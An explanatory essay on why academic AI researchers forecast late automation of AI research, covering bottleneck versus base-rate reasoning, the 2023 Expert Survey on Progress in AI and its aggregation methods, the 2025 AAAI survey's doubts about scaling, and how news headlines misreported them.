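# Why academic AI researchers doubt that AI research will soon be automated

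## Automating AI research, and two kinds of reason for expecting it late

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers without human help. The idea is about as old as the field. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined that thinking machines would sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and in the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines. People care about it because systems that could do AI research might build more capable successors, which would do it better still, and progress could speed up a great deal.

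AI companies now set dates for automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an "automated AI researcher". Academic opinion has been far more cautious. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), put full automation of the AI researcher's job decades away. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current methods would yield general AI. But researchers can arrive at a date like 2060 for very different reasons, and how much weight the date deserves depends on those reasons.

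### What AI researchers do

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI published interviews with eight AI researchers about their work. As Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, tells it, they described a loop: form a hypothesis, build an experiment, look at the result, start again. ("R&D" is research and development.)

A researcher might suspect that a language model could manage with "sparse" attention. Attention is the part of the model that determines which other words are relevant to the current one, and the sparse kind saves computing power by skipping most of the comparisons. The researcher must first decide that the idea is worth a month of work. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least that long implementing different kinds of sparse attention. The researcher then writes the code, which at first does not run, and later runs but gives wrong numbers. Next,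 the researcher trains models with it, and at large scale someone has to watch the training runs for signs of failure and sometimes fix them while they are in progress. Finally, the researcher has to judge whether the result is real or caused by a bug, and write the paper.

Owen's interviewees described planning as vital but fairly quick, and said coding and debugging take up most of the time, even for senior people. So an AI system could take over most of a researcher's hours without taking over the planning that determines whether the work is worthwhile.

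Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, splitting the work at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings, which OpenAI summarises as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output under those headings, every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

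### Single tasks, the whole job, and general AI

Task automation means that AI does one piece of this work. For example, a researcher gives it a codebase, asks it to replace ordinary attention with sparse attention, and gets back a measured result. Under job automation, AI does all of the work, including choosing the tasks, without a researcher to assign them.

Most published figures are about tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, which is consistent with the company still calling humans "central to AI development". Epoch AI rates AI's contribution on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises,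 corrects its course and approves the output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This growth is very fast, but people are still in charge of the work that AI leads.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. But a working researcher has to complete all these stages repeatedly, to a standard that others can build on. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *AI for Auto-Research* that end-to-end systems do not yet consistently reach the acceptance standards of major venues.

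The automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 "can work under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet its target without automating the whole job in the strict sense. Pistillo and colleagues use a much stricter standard, under which AI agents develop their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorization. They find that, so far, companies have handed over decision-making to AI less than any other part of the work.

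Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, is another separate milestone. Some definitions are much more demanding than others. An AGI worth the name could presumably do AI research, but AI research might be automated well before AGI arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that order: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Someone could therefore doubt that AGI is near and still expect AI research to be automated soon.

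One more distinction cuts across all of these. A thing is feasible when someone could do it, and adoption is people actually doing it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A single task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. An occupation counted as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose a company's agents could decide perfectly well whether to start an expensive training run, but its board insists on a human signature. The decision is feasible for AI and the company has not adopted it. Law, habit and distrust are good reasons to expect late adoption, and no reason at all to expect late feasibility. (A reckless company could even hand the job over before its machines did it well.)

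### Bottlenecks, base rates and trend lines

A bottleneck argument gives a reason for a late date by naming a specific obstacle. It has three premises:

1. AI research needs X.
2. Present AI systems lack X, or lack enough of it.
3. X will not arrive soon.

X may be an ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running, or a resource, such as computing power. Only the claim that X will not arrive soon bears on the date, and it is the claim people most often leave out. One of Owen's interviewees described asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. If the agent is unreliable, the researcher can't tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. This is a good reason to think that research needs reliability and that the systems of 2024 lacked it, but it doesn't show how long reliability will take to arrive. Owen therefore recorded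 separately which interviewees expected each obstacle to shrink substantially within five years.

People usually defend the claim about timing by arguing that scaling will not deliver X. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, while keeping largely the same methods. If scaling is enough, X will arrive roughly as fast as companies can spend money, but if X needs a new idea, nobody can plan when that idea will come. Methods are always changing in small ways, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a given advance counts as scaling.

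Base-rate caution takes the rate at which similar forecasts or projects have succeeded in the past and applies it to the present one, without identifying a specific obstacle. Someone who knows that most kitchen renovations overrun will doubt a builder's completion date without knowing anything about the plumbing. The result depends mostly on the choice of past cases, known as the reference class. One possible class is forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s, another is dated targets that AI companies have announced since 2020, and a third is attempts to automate a skilled occupation. The automation of AI research belongs to all three, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same success rate.

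Trend extrapolation, unlike both, extends a measured trend into the future. Epoch AI calls this the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting. The best-known trend is in the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can reliably complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this length rose for Claude models from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, and that it now doubles about every four months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is between five and six doublings from twelve hours, so at that rate AI would reach it around the start of 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations of this sort that put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028.

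Neither extrapolation nor base-rate caution needs a theory of what research requires. Extrapolation uses the technology's past progress, while base-rate caution uses the record of past predictions about it, so the two can support opposite conclusions. People often make bottleneck arguments in reply to extrapolation, accepting that the trend may well continue but objecting that it measures the wrong thing. Epoch AI itself raises a version of this objection, noting that such trends rely on what is easy to measure and miss much of the messiness of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

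People mix these reasons. For example, someone might argue that X will not arrive soon because such abilities have always taken decades. They are making a bottleneck argument, since they point to a specific obstacle, but they rely on base-rate caution to estimate how long it will last.

### Two professors who both say 2060

Imagine two professors, Marsh and Keller, who both predict that AI will first be able to do an AI researcher's whole job in 2060. Marsh says that AI cannot yet judge which experiments are worth running, that scaling will not fix this, and that the idea needed to fix it is decades away. Keller chose a late date because the AI forecasts Keller has followed over a whole career have usually been too early, and has no opinion about what AI lacks.

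Anthropic tested the research judgment of various Claude models using 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 was judged to have suggested the better step 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

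This evidence bears directly on Marsh's reason, and Marsh should expect automation sooner. The 64% figure does not mean that the model has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments at which the human had erred. The rise is harder to dismiss, because an ability that was supposed to be out of reach for decades improved measurably in five months. Marsh can fairly answer that picking the next step in a session is not the same as picking a problem worth a year's work. Anthropic agrees that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and allows that more computing power and data may be unable to supply a great researcher's judgment. But Anthropic also describes paradigm-shifting ideas in AI as arriving "years apart", so waiting for one such idea would not normally take decades. To keep 2060, Marsh has to explain why several such ideas are necessary, or why this one is unusually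 hard. Marsh should become more confident if scores on tests of judgment stay flat across several generations of larger models.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far the same experiment should move Keller. Suppose that one forecast in twenty in Keller's reference class came true on time, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that a result like Anthropic's is three times as likely if research automation is close as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%, up from 5%. This is a meaningful increase, but Keller still thinks the early forecast is probably wrong. The factor of three may also be too high. If impressive demonstrations also accompanied the forecasts that failed, another one is only weak evidence, and the factor falls towards one.

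Keller's view should change with news about how AI forecasts have turned out. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In September 2026 it reported that it had met the goal. Keller should count this as a dated AI forecast that came true on time, though perhaps give it less weight because OpenAI set the target, defined the intern and did the measuring. Marsh can largely ignore it, since a system that works under direction does not have to pick out the experiments worth running. If OpenAI has not produced an automated researcher by the end of March 2028, Keller gains another case of a forecast that was too early. Whether the miss also supports Marsh's argument would depend on its cause, and a shortage of chips, for example, would not support it.

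Keller can also change position without any new event, on being persuaded that the reference class was the wrong one.

A third possibility is that respondents have little or no reason for the date they give. A busy person who has never considered the matter may type in a year simply because the questionnaire asks for one. Grace and colleagues distinguish forecasts based on an explicit model from forecasts based on judgment, and place their own survey in the second group. Judgment can include careful reasoning, but the number alone does not show whether it did. One warning sign is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. If a person's date shifts by decades when someone rephrases the question, it was not based on an obstacle or a track record. The average of many guesses can still be fairly accurate if their errors point in different directions,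 but averaging does not help when everyone errs in the same direction.

The reasons behind these forecasts help people who use them, such as a government deciding how soon to prepare or a student choosing a career, decide what to watch and how long to rely on a forecast. If late dates mostly rest on Marsh's kind of reason, tests of research judgment are an early warning, and a few good results should bring the dates forward sharply. An old forecast of this kind can also go out of date quickly, because it is only as good as its claim about what AI could not do. Forecasts based on Keller's kind of reason go out of date more slowly but provide less early warning.

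The kind of reason also affects whose opinion to ask for. Someone who has spent twenty years building AI systems may well know things about the obstacles that outsiders don't, so their expertise adds weight to a bottleneck argument. But the track record of AI forecasts is public, and a historian or a professional forecaster can read it at least as well as a professor of machine learning. If a thousand AI researchers say 2060 because past forecasts were too early, they are all relying on the same piece of evidence, and their expertise in AI adds very little to it.

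## When published AI authors expected AI to do AI research

The fullest record of when AI researchers expect machines to take over their own work is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in October 2023, after similar rounds in 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the group also ran a round in 2024, with "results coming soon". It does not appear to have published them by December 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest available. Respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the survey predates OpenAI's research agents and Anthropic's tests of research judgment.

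### Who answered

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They identified about 21,800 people and found working email addresses for 18,459, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to take part. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that typically took about 16 minutes.

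A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could still mislead if respondents and non-respondents held different views. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

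The sample is therefore somewhat more academic than the field it came from, though it includes company researchers. Grace and colleagues do not publish how many respondents worked in universities and in companies, and they do not compare the two groups' predicted dates. They did check whether details they had looked up about respondents, including type of employer, correlated with their answers about human-level AI. Most did not, and the exceptions they name are gender and region. This makes a large gap between academic and industry dates unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about when AI could do an AI researcher's job, because fewer than half as many people answered that question.

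The regional difference in forecasts has little effect on the published average. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Since people in Asia replied less often, that average is probably a little too late. But graduates of Asian universities already made up nearly two-fifths of respondents, so a rough correction for their lower response rate moves the date by only about a year.

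To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Each person estimated when machines could do four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. The team analysed 1,714 answers about when machines could do every task and 774 about when they could do every job. Because the selection was random, the group answering each question should differ from the full sample only by chance.

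### The dates for AI research

Three of the 39 tasks are AI research. The easiest is to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further. The machine gets a one-sentence description of the task, then has to download an open model and raise its score on a chosen benchmark without more human help. A harder task is to replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference, to the standard of a public challenge for reproducing published results. The hardest is to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study that helps answer it, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

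That last task includes much of what a researcher does, but a person still supplies the question, so a forecast for it doesn't cover the whole job.

For the whole job there is a separate question. AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents in the previous round how many years would pass before four "present-day occupations" became fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The 2023 questions are nearly identical. Two still broader questions cover all human work:

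- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, judged by the same standard.

Each date below is the year when the aggregate forecast, an average of all respondents' answers, reaches a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues give some of the dates as a number of years from 2023, and these are converted to calendar years here.

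| Milestone | What it covers | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model | single task | by 2028 |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | single task | 2035 (12 years) |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | single task | 2042 (19 years) |
| HLMI | every task | 2047 |
| AI researcher | one whole job | between 2050 and 2116 |
| FAOL | every job | 2116 |

The entry for the AI researcher's job is a range because Grace and colleagues plot the date without printing the year. In their chart of milestones ordered by date, AI researcher comes after surgeon and after solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents put at 2050, but before full automation of labor (FAOL). The date hardly depended on where people published. Respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences used in earlier rounds, differed from the rest by less than half a year.

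People also skipped this question more than any other ordinary question in the survey. About one in ten of those who saw it in the form "how many years until" left it blank. Grace and colleagues offer no explanation. The question may have come last in a list of four, as it did in 2022. People may also find it harder to predict when a job will be automated if they know the job well.

In the table, respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, but an automated AI researcher some time after 2050. This is puzzling because AI research consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do an AI researcher's job. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, at 69 years, though they look like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. It also appeared in the 2016 and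 2022 surveys.

This matters for the date given for automating the AI researcher's job because the same people answered that question just before the one about FAOL. Whatever led them to give late dates for all jobs may also have led them to give a late date for this one. A reader can fairly cite the same survey to support an early date for automated AI research, using HLMI, which includes every research task, or a late date, using the question about the occupation.

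### From thousands of answers to one year

A year such as 2047 is the result of a four-step calculation, and few respondents may have had that year in mind.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the chance of reaching the milestone to rise to 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for high-level machine intelligence). This second form of the question tends to produce later dates.

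Second, the team turns each person's three points into a smooth curve that gives a probability for every future year. They use the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k*, which sets how the curve bends, and a scale θ, which stretches it over more or fewer years. When *k* is 2, the chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

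Third, they take the mean of all the curves, year by year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this mean curve the aggregate forecast. Fourth, they find the year when that curve crosses 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Adams expects a 10%, 50% and 90% chance after 5, 15 and 35 years, and Brandt expects the same chances after 50, 150 and 350 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 9 years fits Adams's answers almost exactly, and one with the same shape and a scale of 90 years fits Brandt's. After 39 years, Adams's curve is at 93% and Brandt's is at 7%. Their mean is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is 39 years, or 2062 if the survey took place in 2023.

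Adams's own even-odds year is 2038 and Brandt's is 2173, so the combined date of 2062 matches neither. Adams is nearly sure that the event will have happened by then, and Brandt is nearly sure that it will not have. The combined date is much closer to Adams's because Adams's curve rises quickly and is almost at its maximum before Brandt's has risen much.

Some respondents wrote "never". The team recorded this as 100 million years, so those people's curves stay at practically zero throughout. If Brandt had written "never", the mean of the two curves would rise towards 50% but not reach it within any relevant timeframe. With thousands of respondents, a minority who answer "never" have little effect on the early part of the aggregate forecast but a large effect on the late part.

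### What a different method changes

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that many respondents disagreed in much the same way as Adams and Brandt. Their probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or by 2100 form two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The published date for a 50% chance of FAOL, 2116, is therefore partly a compromise between these two groups rather than a typical respondent's view.

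One of Adamczewski's four changes to the analysis was to replace the gamma curves with more flexible ones. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through three points, and some of the original fits were very bad. One respondent had given a 90% chance at 150 years, where the fitted curve was at 99.98%. The change made almost no difference to the combined forecast because most of the original fits were acceptable.

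Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean mattered much more. Suppose a third respondent, Cole, gives 10, 30 and 70 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. Cole's curve always lies between the other two, so it is the median curve. The mean of the three curves reaches those levels after about 8, 34 and 220 years, because Adams's answers make it reach 10% earlier and Brandt's make it reach 90% much later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone checked, including the AI researcher's job.

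The third change was to pool HLMI and FAOL, treating them as two wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. The results differ a good deal from the originals:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

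Using the median removes the strange date of 2843, which helps anyone who wants to know what most respondents believed, but it also lowers the estimated chance of early automation. The original HLMI curve reaches a one-in-five chance in 2031, and the new curve doesn't reach it until 2048. If every respondent is about equally likely to be right, the mean is the better choice, because it counts a minority that expects automation soon in proportion to its size. The median is the same whether the earliest quarter of respondents say 2030 or 2045, a difference that would matter to a government deciding how soon to prepare. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience.

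A different weakness of pooling is that the resulting date, 2073, averages answers to two questions that people treated very differently, without explaining why they did so. Adamczewski is still moderately confident that pooling helps, and a single figure has the practical benefit of stopping people from picking whichever date suits them. Of seven recent articles that cited a headline date from the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one gave both.

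The fourth change, the one Adamczewski is most confident about, was to show how widely respondents disagreed. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Respondents seem not to have known how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10% said "a lot".

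The survey shows only that an average of very different views reaches a 50% chance of AI research being automated in about the second half of the century or later. It doesn't support the stronger claim that AI researchers expect automation then. Respondents this divided probably had several kinds of reasons, and any explanation of the late average date has to account for the many who gave an early one.

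### Did anyone ask for their reasons?

Neither the preprint nor the journal version of the survey reports why respondents chose their dates. The timing questions called for numerical answers. AI Impacts mentions in a footnote that a random subset of respondents also received open-response questions. If any of these asked for the reasoning behind a date, neither paper includes the replies. The only written answers on timing that Grace and colleagues summarise are about which jobs machines will take over last.

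While preparing the surveys, AI Impacts had people take the questionnaire and talk aloud about what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer. This was done to improve the wording, and the papers include little of what these people said. Published recordings of people answering the AI researcher question this way would be more useful for understanding researchers' doubts than another thousand forecast dates.

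The remaining evidence is indirect. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had previously given to when something like HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Most of the dates therefore probably didn't come from a worked-out argument about obstacles. But respondents could have had reasons for their dates without having studied forecasting. Someone who has spent years failing to make a robot fold towels has learned something about how hard that is, even if they have never thought about HLMI.

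Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. They then extended each answer at a constant rate, so an area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need twenty years for the whole. The median projection reached human level 19 years after the survey, in about 2042. Assuming a constant rate probably makes this date too late, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. But the date is for half of all areas reaching human level, which is a much weaker condition than machines doing everything.

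The median projection is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. Most respondents' experience of their own area therefore fits the earlier date reasonably well, and those who gave a much later date must have been relying on something else. They may have been thinking of obstacles outside their own area, such as physical work or the parts of a job that no benchmark covers. They may have distrusted the straight-line projection, or they may have taken a question about whole jobs to be about when employers would actually replace people. Each of these reasons would lead to the same answer on the questionnaire.

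## What the AAAI survey's doubt about scaling does and does not say

The 2023 Expert Survey collected dates but not the reasons for them. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, came closer to collecting a reason because it asked about a particular method, scaling. Its respondents' doubt about scaling could support an argument that AI research will be automated late, but only in combination with several other claims that they did not make.

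### Who answered, and how many

AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025, in the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel's 24 experienced researchers wrote it with some outside contributors, and each chapter includes a short summary of how the wider AAAI community answered questions on its topic. The main text of a chapter therefore gives the opinion of a few senior people, while the percentages come from the community.

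Of the 475 participants, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and a little over half were in North America. AAAI's introduction gives no response rate and doesn't compare the people who replied with those who didn't. Grace and colleagues made that comparison for the 2023 Expert Survey.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so many of the percentages describe only some of them. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. AAAI doesn't give a number for AI agents, but it was almost certainly 167, because seven of the percentages in the AI agents summary correspond to whole numbers of people out of 167. For example, 68.86% is 115 people and 29.34% is 49.

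It is unclear how many people answered the questions about AGI. The 76% who had doubts were about 127 people if 167 answered, or 361 if every respondent did. Even with 167 answers, the margin of error from chance would be only six or seven percentage points, so a majority of those who chose the topic clearly had doubts. The greater worry is that people who choose to answer questions about AGI may be unusually hopeful about it or unusually tired of hearing about it.

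### What they were doubting

In a single sentence, the report's chapter on AGI states that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as current. Reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering, were new at the time. AAAI's chapter on reasoning lists them among the research that addresses the weaknesses of language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* likewise presents them as a way forward now that scaling is disappointing. Respondents who saw them that way could watch AI improve quickly through 2025 and 2026 and still think they were right about scaling, because companies had changed the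 method as well as the scale. Any who counted reasoning models as part of the current approach would have to treat the same progress as evidence against their answer.

The survey produced several related results:

| Topic | What respondents thought | Share | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI | 76% | none |
| Neural networks | not enough for AGI on their own | 84% | none |
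| Reasoning | human level needs at least half symbolic methods | 61.8% | none |
| Factuality and trustworthiness | will not be solved soon | about 60% | "soon" |
| Priorities | an acceptable balance of risk and benefit matters more than pursuing AGI directly | 77% | none |

The 84% figure, which RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports, is about whether neural networks are sufficient, while the 76% figure is about scaling. Someone who hopes for a new kind of neural network could doubt scaling and still think neural networks are sufficient. The 77% figure is about what the field should aim for, so it isn't evidence about when anything will happen.

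Symbolic methods use explicit rules and logic, whereas neural networks learn patterns from data. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 24.8% said at least three quarters and 38.2% said a quarter or less, which leaves 37% who apparently said half. Half is also a natural answer for someone who isn't sure what the question means, and it is hard to say what half would mean here. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic. By that standard, an AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the output is already partly symbolic, and a large part of machine-learning research is this kind of work. Of the people who took the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, so they know the subject well, but some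 of them will be fond of it.

The result on factuality is the only one that mentions timing, and it is unclear whether "soon" meant two years or twenty. A factual system does not output false statements, and a trustworthy one must also be robust, understandable and respectful of human values. Respondents may have had different things in mind, since 59% agreed that trustworthiness is currently ill-defined. AI research needs some of these qualities, but "solved" is a much higher standard than a laboratory requires. Human researchers make mistakes too, and colleagues and repeat experiments catch some of them. An agent becomes useful once checking its work takes less effort than doing the work, and it could do the whole job once it catches its own errors about as well as a good research group does.

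### From doubting scaling to expecting a late date

To get from the 76% to a late date for automating the whole of an AI researcher's job, someone would need an argument like this:

1. Scaling up current approaches will not produce AGI.
2. AGI therefore needs new methods.
3. Those methods will not arrive and mature soon.
4. AI cannot do a researcher's whole job without AGI.
5. So AI will not do a researcher's whole job soon.

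The 76% figure supports the first claim only as probably true. A respondent who answered "unlikely" could still see a one-in-four chance, which would be too large for a government to ignore. The second claim follows from the first if AGI is possible.

The date depends on the third claim, which AAAI did not ask about. Its question concerned only scaling, but AI companies also look for new methods while they scale up their models. Many respondents evidently wanted that search to continue. Among those who answered the factuality questions, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures important or very important for improving factuality.

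A New York Times article of May 2025, excerpted by Slashdot, does address timing. It argues that the missing idea could arrive tomorrow, but that the industry would then need years to develop it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't imply a delay of decades. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. If a comparable idea arrived in 2027 and took equally long, it would be in wide use by 2032. A date like 2060 therefore needs a further reason, as Marsh's did.

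How long the wait will be depends on what is missing, and people who doubt scaling disagree about that. Fortune (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. But LeCun has called hybrids of symbolic methods and neural networks "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, so he would presumably reject the remedy that most of AAAI's respondents favoured. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for arguing that general methods with more computing power beat hand-built knowledge, thinks adding symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". If supporters of hybrids are right, symbolic methods have provided half of the answer for decades, and the remaining work of combining them with neural networks is difficult but well defined, whereas LeCun's view implies that the missing part may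 be something nobody has built yet.

The fourth claim depends on what AGI means. ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), an extract from the newspaper El País, quotes the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, whose definition of AGI includes self-awareness. By that definition, AI could do all research and still not be AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a definition closer to the needs of research, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. It finds that current models fall furthest short in basic abilities, particularly long-term memory storage. Researchers need to remember earlier experiments, so this gap could delay automated research as well as AGI, although written notes might be an adequate substitute. Whether doubt about AGI extends to automated research therefore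 depends on which of the missing abilities research requires.

### Two people who both answer "unlikely"

Suppose that Okafor and Lindqvist both tell AAAI that scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI. Okafor thinks research is a narrower target, and sees a 20% chance that scaled-up current methods alone will be able to do a researcher's whole job by 2030. If they fall short, Okafor sees a 45% chance that new methods, combined with the larger models, will make up the difference in time. Okafor's total is

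0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.56

so Okafor thinks automated AI research by 2030 is more likely than not. Lindqvist puts both chances at 5%, which gives a total of just under 10%. They have given the same answer to AAAI's question, and most of the difference between them comes from how soon they expect new methods, which the question left out.

Okafor might also expect AI research to be automated first, and the automated researchers to then discover the new method that AGI requires. "Unlikely" would then be the right answer to a question about scaling alone, even though scaling had produced the automated researchers.

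The doubt should still affect the date. If Okafor had begun with a 60% chance that scaling alone would suffice, the total would have been 78%, so losing confidence in scaling lowers Okafor's total by 22 percentage points. The date also becomes harder to predict, because nobody can plan a discovery. Someone who trusted in scaling but is persuaded by the 76% should therefore expect a later and less certain date. How much later depends on what that person expects from new methods.

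### The same doubt in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues within about three years, or about 5% of everyone who qualified. Of the 327, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States.

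Respondents were asked whether scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given all the computing power and data that could come to exist this century. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, and their average guess was 47%. This 30-point overestimate was the largest error of its kind in the survey.

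The 83% who disagreed in 2022 and AAAI's 76% are too different to show that opinion shifted slightly towards scaling. The two surveys reached different people, and a respondent could reject the 2022 statement because of a single stubborn problem in language processing. The older result does show that doubt about scaling was widespread well before the disappointments that people blamed for it in 2025. That doubt was a poor predictor of the pace of progress, since AI improved very quickly over the next four years. The doubters may still have been right about scaling, because methods changed too.

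Michael and colleagues also asked about the consequences of AI, so we can check whether real people combine these views as Okafor does. In their survey, 73% thought AI could plausibly automate enough labor this century to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If 83% rejected the idea that scaling would be enough, then at least 56% held both views. (The figure is approximate, because each percentage leaves out people who did not take a side.) Another question found that 57% considered recent large-scale models significant steps towards AGI, so at least 40% thought so while denying that scaling would be enough. These beliefs are weaker than Okafor's, since something plausible this century may be neither likely nor soon. Still, a large share of these researchers doubted scaling and thought AI could matter a great deal.

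### What the newspapers made of it

Many news reports described AAAI's result accurately in the text but less accurately in the headline. *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) ran under a headline that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", but it begins with the correct and much narrower point that most doubt current approaches will achieve AGI. *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* (Landymore) reports the question about scaling correctly under a headline that calls the industry's spending a "dead end". Live Science also used "dead end" and narrowed the question to large language models.

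Someone who thinks scaling is insufficient may well believe that large models will be part of a system that works, as people who favour symbolic hybrids generally do. Calling scaling a "dead end" implies instead that researchers will have to abandon it and go back to an earlier point. Readers who know only the headlines will think that researchers expect the current work to be useless, and may then expect every advance, including automated research, to come very late.

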